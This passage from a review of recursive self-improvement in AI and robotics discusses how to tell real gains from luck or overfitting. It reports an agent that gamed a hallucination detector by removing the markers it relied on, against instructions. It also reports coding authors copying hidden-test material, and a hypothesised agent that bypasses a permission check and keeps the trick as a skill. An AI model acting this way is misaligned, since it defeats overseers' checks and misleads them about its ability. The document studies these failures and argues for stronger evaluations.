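The review found no robot system that passes either stage under proper controls. The HARBOR system used earlier experience to cut the time it took to redesign its training for stacking three cubes from four hours to 30 minutes, but that experience included the same task. Earlier experience can also hurt performance. In a Minecraft experiment, an agent with related experience succeeded at a tool-making stage 5% of the time, compared with 15% for an agent with none.

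Software provides better evidence because it is easier to test. In a system called HyperAgents, the part that makes the changes can edit itself. On a simulated task of designing rewards for a four-legged robot, the median score was 0.372 when this part edited itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed, with five runs of each. Researchers then moved evolved improvers to a new subject, grading olympiad mathematics, and stopped them from editing themselves further. The evolved improvers raised the score there by 0.630, while the original improver did not raise it at all. This is fairly direct evidence that the evolved improvers were better at making improvements. Other results are weaker. When an evolved research agent called AIDE² took over the job of improving agents, it reached 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the version that people had designed.

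### Learning or luck

Even the simpler claim that a system learns from its own attempts needs a control. Suppose a program writes each new version from scratch and its scores are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. If we keep the best version so far, its expected score after n attempts is n/(n + 1). Over the first five attempts, the expected best score rises from 0.50 to 0.83, although the program has learned nothing.

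*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a gain as self-improvement only by comparison with a *control lineage*, a parallel series of versions written with less help. In the experiments, a coding system based on Claude writes programs that control a simulated two-armed robot. It revises each program after seeing how the last version did on a set of table layouts, but in the control lineage it starts from scratch each time. The researchers then test both lineages on layouts that neither has seen.

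Revised programs did better than rewrites by an average of 15 percentage points per round and came out ahead in all eight campaigns that compared them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. But when Bai and colleagues compared only the best program from each side, revision won five campaigns and rewriting won three. Rewrites varied widely, from 4 successes in 45 layouts to 44 in the same campaign, so a few tries often included a very good one. Revision produced good programs more reliably, but there is little evidence that its best programs were better than the best rewrites.

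A second experiment added a lineage that revised its previous version without seeing the results on the development layouts, though it could still do practice runs. On 45 hidden layouts, it beat rewriting by 8.7 on average, while revision with the results beat rewriting by 10.2. Most of the advantage therefore came from having an earlier version to work on. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three campaigns, all on the same task.

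The system that writes the programs never changes in these experiments. Bai and colleagues say that the recursion is in the robot's program, not in the system that writes it. By the standard of the robotics review, this is a fixed improver producing better behaviour.

They also had to protect the hidden tests. In 58 earlier campaigns run without isolation, they found five in which the author had read and copied material from other campaigns. One starting program closely resembled an earlier candidate that had already run on the hidden layouts. They left all those campaigns out of their results and now draw the layouts for the final exam only after the program is finished.

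### Gains that are too narrow

A system can also raise its score without improving at what the test is meant to measure. In another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal was to stop a language model from inventing the results of commands it had never run. The program printed special markers whenever a command ran, and a detector looked for imitations of those markers in the model's own text. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. A more genuine solution scored 1.67 out of 2.

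Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that better performance doesn't show that a system is still safe. They imagine a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task, and stores the trick as a reusable skill that later versions may inherit. A fixed test that ignores permissions will keep rewarding the trick.

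Rare failures are hard to catch even when a test covers them. In the robot experiments, the final exam required at least 95 successes in 100 attempts and no safety stops, which were triggered by events such as the robot pushing an object out of its workspace. Nine campaigns on stacking three bowls reached between 78 and 95 successes, but each had at least three safety stops, so none passed. A program that triggers a safety stop in 1% of attempts would have a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without one.

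*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes coding agents that improved on robot evaluations they could consult, then lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when conditions changed in ways they hadn't seen. Because a higher total score can hide losses on individual tasks, it recommends checking each new version on each task that earlier versions could do, much as game-playing programs are tested against their earlier versions. It also warns that a held-out test is no longer held out if researchers keep using its results to choose between versions.
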